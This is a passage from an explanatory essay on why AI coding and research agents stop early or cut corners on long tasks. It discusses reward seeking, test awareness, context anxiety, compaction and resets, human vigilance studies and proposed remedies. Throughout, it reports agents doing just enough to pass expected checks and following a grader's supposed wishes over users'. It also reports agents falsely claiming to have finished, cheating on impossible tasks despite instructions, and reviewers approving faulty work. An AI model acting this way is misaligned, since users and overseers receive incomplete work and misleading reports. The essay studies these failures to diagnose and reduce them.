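Fu distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole in the scoring. The agents Fu observed did just enough to pass the check they expected. They didn't alter existing tests or interfere with the scoring, so a monitor that looks for tampering would find nothing wrong. According to Fu, the model card for Claude Haiku 4.5 calls the tendency to stop early or cut corners "agentic laziness".

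The explanation draws on research into reward seeking, the extent to which a model acts on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that this is difficult to measure because a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves identically to one that pursues the user's goal whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

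*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. The researchers trained models on artificial documents about what the grader rewards, so that its supposed preferences conflicted with those of users or developers, and then measured whose preferences the model followed. They did this at several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed only to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Fu reports that as training went on, the model increasingly did what it believed the grader wanted, even when users or developers wanted something else.

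That result makes Fu's account of early stopping more plausible, but the experiment didn't measure stopping. Fu also argues that a model must first suspect it is being tested, but the evidence for this step is weaker. In another OpenAI training run without safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned a possible test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. It stayed at zero in tests of the model's abilities, which are closer to the work where agents stop early. In conversations representative of ordinary use, GPT-5 believed it might be in a test about 10 percent of the time, and GPT-5.1 about 4 percent.

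A model can suspect a test without writing it down. It may also stop early without any such suspicion. If shallow checks were common in training, stopping after a shallow check could have become a habit that persists when there is no grader. Greenblatt favours an explanation of this kind. He suspects that training rewarded models for skipping parts where a failure would be obvious and for not mentioning the omission. He thinks the result is a loose collection of habits that make work look successful, without any deliberate plan to deceive.

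The method used on o3 could test Fu's account. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents saying that graders inspect every file, and another on documents saying that graders read only the final report. If the second copy opened fewer files on the same job, its beliefs about the grader would be the cause. If Fu is right, unchecked work will suffer wherever it comes in a run, so moving a hard-to-check part to the beginning should not protect it.

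### Context anxiety

The best-known case of an agent hurrying near the end of its context window involves Cognition's programming agent, Devin. In September 2025, Cognition rebuilt Devin to use Claude Sonnet 4.5, which, according to Anthropic, tracks how many tokens it has available. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Cognition's engineers found this tracking changed how the model worked.

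As Sonnet 4.5 neared the limit of its context window, it began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished because it acted as if the window were nearly full when plenty of room remained. The engineers called this behaviour context anxiety, and wrote that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left and was "very precise about these wrong estimates".

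Cognition stopped this by making the window appear larger to the model. It switched on Anthropic's test version of the model, which had a window of 1 million tokens, but capped the context at 200,000 tokens. The model went back to working normally. At 180,000 tokens, the ordinary window would have been 90 percent full, while the larger one was only 18 percent full.

This is strong evidence about the cause. The model had no less text to read than before, so if the length of the context or the mistakes in it had caused the shortcuts, raising the limit should not have removed them. The model's estimate of its remaining space is the more likely cause. A context reset should also help, since it gives the model a nearly empty window. However, Nolan gives no figures for how often the model hurried before or after the change, and Anthropic may also have changed other things about how it ran the model.

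Context anxiety didn't make Sonnet 4.5 a worse model overall. The thread *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (2025) quotes Cognition's post "Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5: Lessons and Challenges", which reports that the new Devin was twice as fast as the old one and did 12 percent better on the company's test of junior-developer work.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar behaviour in models solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for 3 disks and 4,095 for 12. According to the paper, every puzzle fitted within the models' output limits. The researchers counted a failure as anxiety-driven if the model gave up and wrote that the task was too long or beyond its limits.

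| Model | Share of failures that were anxiety-driven |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% |
| o4-mini | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model in Cognition's case, is near the bottom. The two behaviours share a name but are probably different. In the puzzles, a model gave a single answer without tools and could give up because the job looked too big, whereas Devin's model hurried after it had done a lot of work.

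Igbinedion and colleagues attribute the failures to poor estimates of the work required. Models that complained about their limits overestimated their token use by 24 percent, while the others underestimated it by 19 percent. But the researchers asked for the estimate after the model had answered, then divided it by the number of tokens the model had used. A model that gives up uses fewer tokens, so an estimate based on the full solution would look too high. The overestimate could therefore result from giving up rather than cause it.

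Complaints about limits were associated with a 15-point drop in accuracy, after controlling for the model and the number of disks. Part of that drop follows from the definition, because a model that abandons a puzzle gets it wrong. Among correct answers, those containing complaints were 54 percent longer.

The training experiment in the same paper is more informative. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no such complaints. The training puzzles all had an even number of disks, and the test puzzles had an odd number. With five disks, the rate of detected anxiety fell from 28 to 12 percent and accuracy rose from 77 to 83 percent, a gain of only two puzzles out of 30. Another copy, trained on all correct solutions including those with complaints, solved just 47 percent. A model can therefore learn to give up from examples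 that contain such complaints, even when every example ends in a correct solution.

### Other explanations

Some complaints about lazy agents stem from changes to the product rather than from how the model was rewarded or how long a run has lasted. In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions. Nolan reports that she concluded the agent had stopped thinking deeply, avoided responsibility and chose the easiest action instead of the best one. Anthropic traced the complaints to the lower default for reasoning and the instruction to keep text short, among other product changes.

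Those product changes began in March 2026, so they don't explain most of Greenblatt's observations of Opus 4.5, which seem to date from before the release of Opus 4.6 that February. But the episode shows that trying to make an agent write less can lead it to do less. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Fortune that training involves the same trade-off. Human graders used to prefer long answers because they looked thorough. Long answers cost more, so developers began to encourage brevity, but if they go too far, models do less than users ask.

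Agents may also cut corners when a task looks impossible. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* describes Anthropic's research on patterns of activity inside a model that function somewhat like emotions. As a model kept failing tests, a pattern associated with desperation became active, and this pattern was linked to attempts to get around the tests. The essay suggests that training could strengthen this link, because developers choose tasks that the model usually fails.

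This may help explain cheating on very hard tasks. According to Nolan, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible programming tasks, including one to change code that didn't exist. Redwood Research reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on about 20 percent of impossible tasks even when clearly instructed not to. But opening 80 files was possible, and so was the conversion to asynchronous code. Neither case is reported to have involved the repeated failures that activated the pattern in Anthropic's research.

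The same essay argues that training may discourage agents from stopping at all. Many training tasks have no user to report a problem to, so an agent that admits it is stuck gets no reward. Tasks that do reward admitting this are probably short, such as a request to edit a file that doesn't exist. A model might therefore learn never to report that it can't finish after working for a long time. The essay has no direct evidence about how companies design these tasks.

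This can be reconciled with the idea that training teaches agents to stop early, because under both accounts the agent rarely earns a reward for honestly reporting that it has done 60 files and 20 remain. If it can't complete the work, it can continue until it finds a way around the test, or it can stop and claim success. Its choice may depend on how easily the grader can check the result. Greenblatt saw a lot of outright cheating from Opus 4.6 on very hard tasks that a program couldn't grade cleanly.

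An agent might also do poor work because of the task's subject. Greenblatt had heard that an earlier Anthropic model made up bad reasons why certain safety research wasn't useful, apparently because of what the research was about. He tried one prompt on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and couldn't clearly reproduce this. A fair test would give an agent the same steps twice, with a different stated purpose each time, and compare the results. Any effect of the subject should appear from the first step, so the subject alone wouldn't explain why an agent checks 80 invoices properly and skips the last 20.

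## Breaks, fresh starts and other remedies

Mackworth found that a half-hour rest fully restored his observers' ability to catch double jumps. Developers interrupt agents too, but compaction and context resets work by changing what the model reads, not by giving it time to recover. Experiments on human breaks are still useful because they show how to test which part of an interruption helps.

### Rest and task switching in people

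A break gives people both rest and a change of activity. In *Brief and rare mental "breaks" keep you focused*, Ariga and Lleras (2011) argued that a brief change of activity is enough on its own. They proposed that a goal fades when a person keeps it in mind for too long, much as people stop noticing the clothes they are wearing, and that briefly switching to another goal restores it.

The University of Illinois' *Brief diversions vastly improve focus, researchers find* describes an experiment in which 84 people did a repetitive computer task for 50 minutes. Two groups first memorised four digits and had to respond if any of them appeared on the screen. The digits then appeared twice for one of these groups and never for the other. A third group saw the digits but ignored them, and a fourth did only the main task. Performance fell in every group except the one that responded to the digits.

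Each group had only about 21 people, and a much larger experiment did not reproduce the result. Helton and Russell (2012), in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, gave 498 people a visual monitoring task with brief task switches, cues unrelated to the task, or neither. Sensitivity fell and responses slowed by similar amounts in every group. A Bayesian analysis, which can weigh evidence that there is no effect, favoured the switches making no difference.

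*Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) compared task switching with rest. People saw an oval flash every 1.2 seconds and pressed a key if it was 25 millimetres from the centre of the screen instead of 20. After three and a half minutes, they spent nearly two minutes resting, doing another task or continuing with the ovals. Everyone then did the oval task again. The table shows how performance changed across the interruption in the larger of two experiments, which had 521 participants. A′ measures sensitivity, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

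| Activity during the interruption | Change in sensitivity (A′) | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|
| Resting | +0.053 | 12 ms faster |
| Remembering letters | +0.024 | 4 ms slower |
| Watching for a letter | +0.004 | 25 ms slower |
| Remembering the positions of dots | −0.011 | 18 ms slower |
| Continuing with the ovals | −0.043 | 41 ms slower |

Rest brought sensitivity back to about its starting level. The three changes after a task switch were too small to rule out chance, but their order supports the theory that monitoring depletes particular mental resources. People did best after remembering letters, the activity least like watching for ovals. But in the smaller experiment, sensitivity fell as much after watching for a letter as after continuing with the ovals. The session lasted only about seven minutes, so it doesn't show how much rest people need after an hour.

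Other studies have found more benefit from switching. In *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand*, Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues (2016) found that responses slowed less when people had a rest or a demanding intervening task, but neither changed detection accuracy. In *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering*, Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki (2025) gave 45 people a three-minute landscape film, a three-minute test or no break. Accuracy fell significantly only in the group without a break, but mind-wandering increased over time in all three groups.

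*Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of breaks of up to 10 minutes, covering 22 samples and 2,335 participants. It found clearer effects on how people feel than on how well they work. Breaks increased vigour (d = 0.36) and reduced fatigue (d = 0.35), where Cohen's d is the difference between groups in standard deviations. The average effect on performance was 0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.37, so it may be zero.

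On demanding cognitive tasks, breaks had a slightly negative estimated effect on performance (−0.09). Studies with longer breaks found larger benefits, and Albulescu and colleagues suggest that recovery from very demanding work may take more than 10 minutes. But none of the studies with cognitive tasks used breaks longer than five minutes, so it is hard to tell whether the poor result was due to the type of task or the length of the break.

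Pausing work doesn't always give people rest, because waiting for an unannounced restart can itself become a monitoring task. Helton and Russell therefore showed their resting participants how much time remained. In *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World*, Schumann, Steinborn and colleagues (2022) also don't count waiting periods that require alertness as rest. They divide theories of rest into those in which it refills a depleted resource and those in which it relieves a growing aversion to the task. Neither kind of theory gives a reason to expect a pause to help an AI agent.

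### A six-arm test for agents

For an agent, a task switch would only add unrelated text to the context. An experiment on agents therefore needs interruptions that change what the model reads in different ways. Suppose an agent has checked 80 of 100 shuffled invoices. The experimenter saves its context, files and databases, makes six copies, and has every copy check the same last 20 invoices:

1. **Continue.** The harness sends the next request at once.
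2. **Idle pause.** The harness waits an hour, then sends exactly the same context.
3. **Budget message.** The harness adds a true statement that plenty of time and context remain.
4. **Compaction.** A summary replaces the earlier conversation.
5. **Context reset.** A fresh context receives a written handoff.
6. **Reset without past errors.** The harness also resets the context, but first corrects the agent's earlier mistakes in both the handoff and the files.

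The table shows how each possible cause of poor late work would affect the results, compared with continuing.

| Cause | Idle pause | Budget message | Compaction | Context reset | Reset without past errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error rate | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Long context | No change | No change | Better | Better | Better |
| Agent's own errors in the context | No change | No change | Better if the summary omits them | Better if the handoff omits them | Better |
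| Faults in the files | No change | No change | No change | No change | Better |
| Belief that space or time is short | No change | Better | Uncertain | Better | Better |
| Habit of skipping work that graders rarely check | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |

The idle pause is worth including because it should have no effect, so comparing it with the continuing arm shows how often verdicts differ by chance. A difference too large to be chance would suggest a fault in the harness, like the Claude Code bug that cleared the model's reasoning after an idle hour.

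Like the budget message, Cognition's larger window made it look as if more room remained, without shortening the context. A budget message could also help for an unintended reason, such as reminding the agent of the task. Comparing it with a neutral message of the same length would control for this.

Compaction and resets can remove information the agent needs, which could hide any benefit of a shorter context. Repeating the experiment after invoice 10 would measure the harm from losing that information before the agent's work has had much time to get worse. If a reset lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points early in the run but raises it by 4 late, removing the accumulated context probably improved late accuracy by about 7 points. This assumes that a late reset loses no more information than an early one, which may not be true for a search task.

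The experimenter should record how many invoices each copy opens and its accuracy on them. Making five comparisons increases the risk of a false positive. If the experimenter accepts a 1 percent risk for each comparison instead of the usual 5 percent, detecting a rise in accuracy from 90 to 95 percent takes about 640 verdicts per arm, or 32 runs.

### The "pause" in Chatsparent

One published system includes an intervention called PAUSE, but it doesn't test the effect of an idle break. Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues (2026), in *Chatsparent*, built a chat program that displays the Fatigue Index while a model writes and can intervene when the index gets too high. They tried four interventions on one question, using Falcon-7B, a small open model:

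| Intervention | What the program does | Average Fatigue Index | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lets the model write normally | 0.36 | 213 |
| Prompt reinsertion | Puts the original prompt back before the recent text when attention to it falls | 0.32 | 225 |
| Periodic reset | Rebuilds the context from the prompt and recent text every 50 tokens | 0.34 | 222 |
| Entropy control | Makes the choice of words more or less random | 0.31 | 212 |
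| PAUSE | Inserts a one-line check of the model's focus every 30 tokens | 0.31 | 228 |

PAUSE adds text for the model to read, so it is closer to a reminder than to a rest. The results don't show that any answer improved, because the table reports the index instead of accuracy. Some interventions directly change what the index measures. Entropy control, for example, adjusts a quantity that makes up 35 percent of the formula. The experiment used only one question and at most 120 tokens of output, so it provides almost no evidence about agents on long tasks.

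### Anthropic's resets and three-agent harness

In March 2026, Anthropic described experiments in which agents built software for hours without human help. In the earlier ones, one agent broke the specification into a list of tasks, and a coding agent worked through them one feature at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such strong context anxiety that compaction alone didn't fix its performance on long tasks. Context resets fixed it, but they made the harness more complicated, used more tokens and took longer.

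Anthropic dropped the resets with Claude Opus 4.5. It reported that the model had largely stopped showing context anxiety, so the agents ran in one continuous session with automatic compaction. But Greenblatt found that the same model usually stopped early near the end of its context window. Both reports may be accurate, since Greenblatt's tasks were unusually hard to check and Anthropic's new harness had a separate agent that sent unfinished work back. Neither report gives failure rates, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the harness.

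The new harness used three agents:

- **Planner:** turns a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification.
- **Generator:** writes the program in stages called sprints, one feature at a time.
- **Evaluator:** uses the running program as a customer would, reports faults and grades the work against fixed thresholds.

Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed on a contract that listed what the finished work had to do. One contract had 27 criteria for a game's level editor. If the work fell below any threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received detailed feedback.

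Anthropic gave this harness and a single agent the same request, to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent harness produced a working game, though some of the physics was rough and the player couldn't get past one wall. The harness also cost more than 20 times as much to run.

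This comparison used one request, and the developer judged the results by trying the programs. The planner had also expanded the request into 16 features, so the two agents weren't building the same thing. The better result could have come from the plan, the reviews or the extra work. A fairer test would give both the same specification and spend the same amount on each, perhaps by running the single agent 20 times and having the evaluator choose the best program.

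When Opus 4.6 came out, the developer tried to simplify the harness. After many parts were cut at once, the harness performed worse than the original, and it was hard to tell which parts mattered. The developer then removed one part at a time. With Opus 4.6, the generator no longer needed the sprints and worked coherently for more than two hours without them. However, it built programs with fewer features when the planner was removed.

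The evaluator now reviewed the program at the end instead of after every sprint. On tasks that Opus 4.6 could already do reliably, it added cost for little benefit. It was still useful on a harder task, a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build. In the first review, it found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that several instruments had no controls. In the next, it found that the record button didn't record anything. So the better model no longer needed the work divided up, but it still tended to leave features that only looked finished.

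### What compaction and resets lose

Anthropic's account gives no figures for the effect of compaction, but other researchers have measured how much it hurts performance with more recent models. *CompAct-Bench* started with 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three. The researchers interrupted a successful run, had one of 12 models shorten its history to about a tenth of the length, and let the original agent continue. On average, 56.7 percent of these continuations succeeded. Claude Opus 5 wrote the most useful summaries, and 68.5 percent of the continuations that used them succeeded.

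The missing 43 percent is probably an overestimate of the damage from compaction. An agent that solves a task 80 percent of the time has a 51 percent chance of solving it three times in a row, so some of the selected tasks would have failed even without compaction. The benchmark has no comparison runs that continue with the full history, so we can't tell how many. The agent was also allowed only as many further actions as the successful run had used, which left few for looking up lost facts. Most of the contexts were short, with coding runs averaging 8,800 tokens, so compaction had little chance to help.

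The coding tasks also provide a test of a reset without a handoff. Each row of the table covers about 32 tasks:

| Point of interruption | Original files, no history | Agent's files, no history | Agent's files and a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| Halfway | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

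When the agent restarted from the original files, it succeeded less often after later interruptions because it had fewer actions left to do the whole job. When it kept its own files, it could usually finish even if it remembered nothing. A summary of what it had decided and what remained to be done made no clear difference after early interruptions, but raised the success rate by about 14 percentage points after later ones.

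Search tasks had no such protection. Their success rate fell from 52.9 percent after compaction a quarter of the way through to 34.6 percent after compaction at three quarters. The paper found that summaries commonly caused failure in two ways. Agents tended to repeat completed work that the summary had left out, and then ran out of actions. They were also more likely to finish too soon when the summary presented a guess as an established fact, even though compaction is supposed to prevent early stopping.

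Compaction looks better in much longer runs. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on reproducing research papers, rebuilding command-line programs and training small language models. They varied the context limit that triggered compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens and kept the rest of the harness the same. At the lowest limit, the GPT models compacted their contexts 15 to 28 times per run.

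The limit made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. If a longer context had been seriously harming their work, earlier compaction should have helped, unless the losses from summarising cancelled the benefit. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 on reproducing papers with the lowest limit and about 0.60 with limits of 260,000 tokens or more. The study could have missed modest effects because it covered only a few tasks from each benchmark, with two runs per setting. It could also have missed agents' failures to finish, because the scores left out runs that produced no valid submission.

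No other method clearly beat having the model summarise its own work. Saving the full history to a file didn't improve results, even though the agent could read it later. Some cheaper methods made results worse. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on reproducing papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6's score hardly changed. Developers can't assume that a method that works with one model will work with another.

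Scores can also hide the loss of a user's rules. The programming task had three rules against cheating, stated only in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted about one of them and the tenth omitted about two, even though the instructions for writing summaries included keeping constraints. Later summaries drew on earlier ones, so a lost rule didn't come back.

Salle and colleagues found the same weakness in 44 real sessions with programming agents. Summaries dropped 6 percent of requirements about what to build, compared with 36 percent of instructions about how to work and 37 percent of instructions about what to leave alone. An instruction not to touch a folder may exist only in the conversation, whereas a half-built feature is also visible in the files. An agent could lose such an instruction after compaction and then break it, which would look to the user like carelessness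 late in the run. Cheating in the study's runs began before the first compaction, and the study didn't show that losing instructions led agents to cheat.

The timing of compaction matters too. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that waiting until the window is nearly full leaves the agent working with outdated and mistaken text, while compacting at fixed intervals may interrupt a subtask and erase details it still needs. It proposes letting the model decide when to compact. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems now usually compact well before the window is full.

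Sub-agents are another way to keep the context short. The main agent gives each part of the job to a separate agent, which has its own context and returns only a short result. If the job were to check 100 independent invoices, a fresh agent could check each one. This works less well for a software project, because a sub-agent may not know why the main agent made an earlier choice.

Salle and colleagues did not compare sub-agents with compaction under the same harness, leaving that to future work. They cite an earlier study of a related method, in which a model stores a long input outside its context and calls itself on parts of it. With GPT-5, this method outperformed compaction. The compacting agent scored 70.5 on a set of search questions but only 0.1 on a task whose answer depended on almost every line of the input, which is more than a summary can preserve.

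*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* found that shortening the history also made results worse, so a fresh start isn't a safe default. Starting fresh makes most sense when the files hold most of the progress, or when the job divides into independent parts.

### Checklists, loops and reviewers

Other remedies leave the context alone and make it harder for the agent to finish with work missing. The simplest is a checklist of required items, such as the contracts in Anthropic's harness. Agents in *BABA-Bench* did far better when given a verified route through each case, though the route also told them how to do the work. A checklist doesn't help with an item nobody thought to include. The agent can also tick off an item it has done only superficially, as with the record button that didn't record.

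A checklist is safest in a file that the harness shows the agent again after every compaction. A program should tick off items where it can. In Russell's case, the harness could compare the list of 80 files with its record of the files the agent opened, and keep the run from ending when the agent had opened only 11. This would guarantee that the agent opens every file, but not that it works carefully, since it could still ignore the contents.

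A loop sends the agent back to work whenever it tries to stop. In one version, which developers call the "Ralph Wiggum" method, a script keeps restarting the agent. Salle and colleagues used a loop in the research-paper task because agents tended to stop early. If the model wrote a message without a tool call, the harness sent a message telling it to take the next step, start with the most important parts and remember that it had plenty of time. This message is similar to the budget message in the six-arm test, but it also tells the agent to continue. The study had no runs without the loop, so it doesn't show whether the reminder about time or the instruction to continue helped.

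More time doesn't guarantee better work either. Salle and colleagues limited these runs to 10 hours because scores in an earlier 36-hour test had mostly levelled off within the first few hours. A loop also needs a reliable check that the work is complete, because an agent may falsely say it has finished, as Greenblatt's sometimes did. If the task is impossible, a loop that doesn't let the agent stop and say so may encourage it to fake a result.

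A separate reviewer provides a better check than the agent's own report, but it can be lenient. Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, especially in design, where no test can settle whether the work is good. Its first evaluators were not much better. They found real faults but then justified approving the work anyway, and they often tested only the obvious features. The developer read their logs for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote their instructions. After several rounds the grades were reasonable, but the evaluator still missed faults in deeply nested features.

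Signal detection theory can show whether such changes make a reviewer more perceptive or just more willing to complain. Suppose the experimenter plants 20 faults among 200 features:

| Imaginary reviewer | Faults reported | Working features wrongly reported | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 8 of 20 | 2 of 180 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Told to be sceptical | 16 of 20 | 20 of 180 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

The sceptical reviewer catches twice as many faults but is hardly any better at telling faulty features from working ones. More than half of its complaints are false, and an agent that acts on them may break something that works. Anthropic's account describes the faults its evaluator caught but not how many working features it wrongly reported as faulty. Repeated reviews help only if they examine different things. A reviewer with an independent 50 percent chance of catching each fault in each round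 would miss only one in eight after three rounds, but a reviewer that never opens a menu will miss the faults inside it however many rounds it runs.

### Changing the training

Companies that train models can also change the rewards that encourage early stopping. Removing the discount on later rewards helped in the *ProCredit* experiments, but removing a length penalty can lead to unnecessary work. Rewarding each completed part of a job helps only if the grader checks that the part is complete.

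Training could also give models practice at continuing after compaction. Cursor already has its model summarise its own work during reinforcement learning, according to Salle and colleagues. *RECAP* (2026) trains search and programming agents with a limit of 32,000 tokens and up to three compactions per run. If models learn to stop early because training runs that outgrow the context window get no reward, letting those runs continue after compaction should remove that incentive. Practice may explain why GPT-5.4 handled frequent compaction better than GPT-5.3-Codex did, although Salle and colleagues note that GPT-5.4 may just write better summaries.
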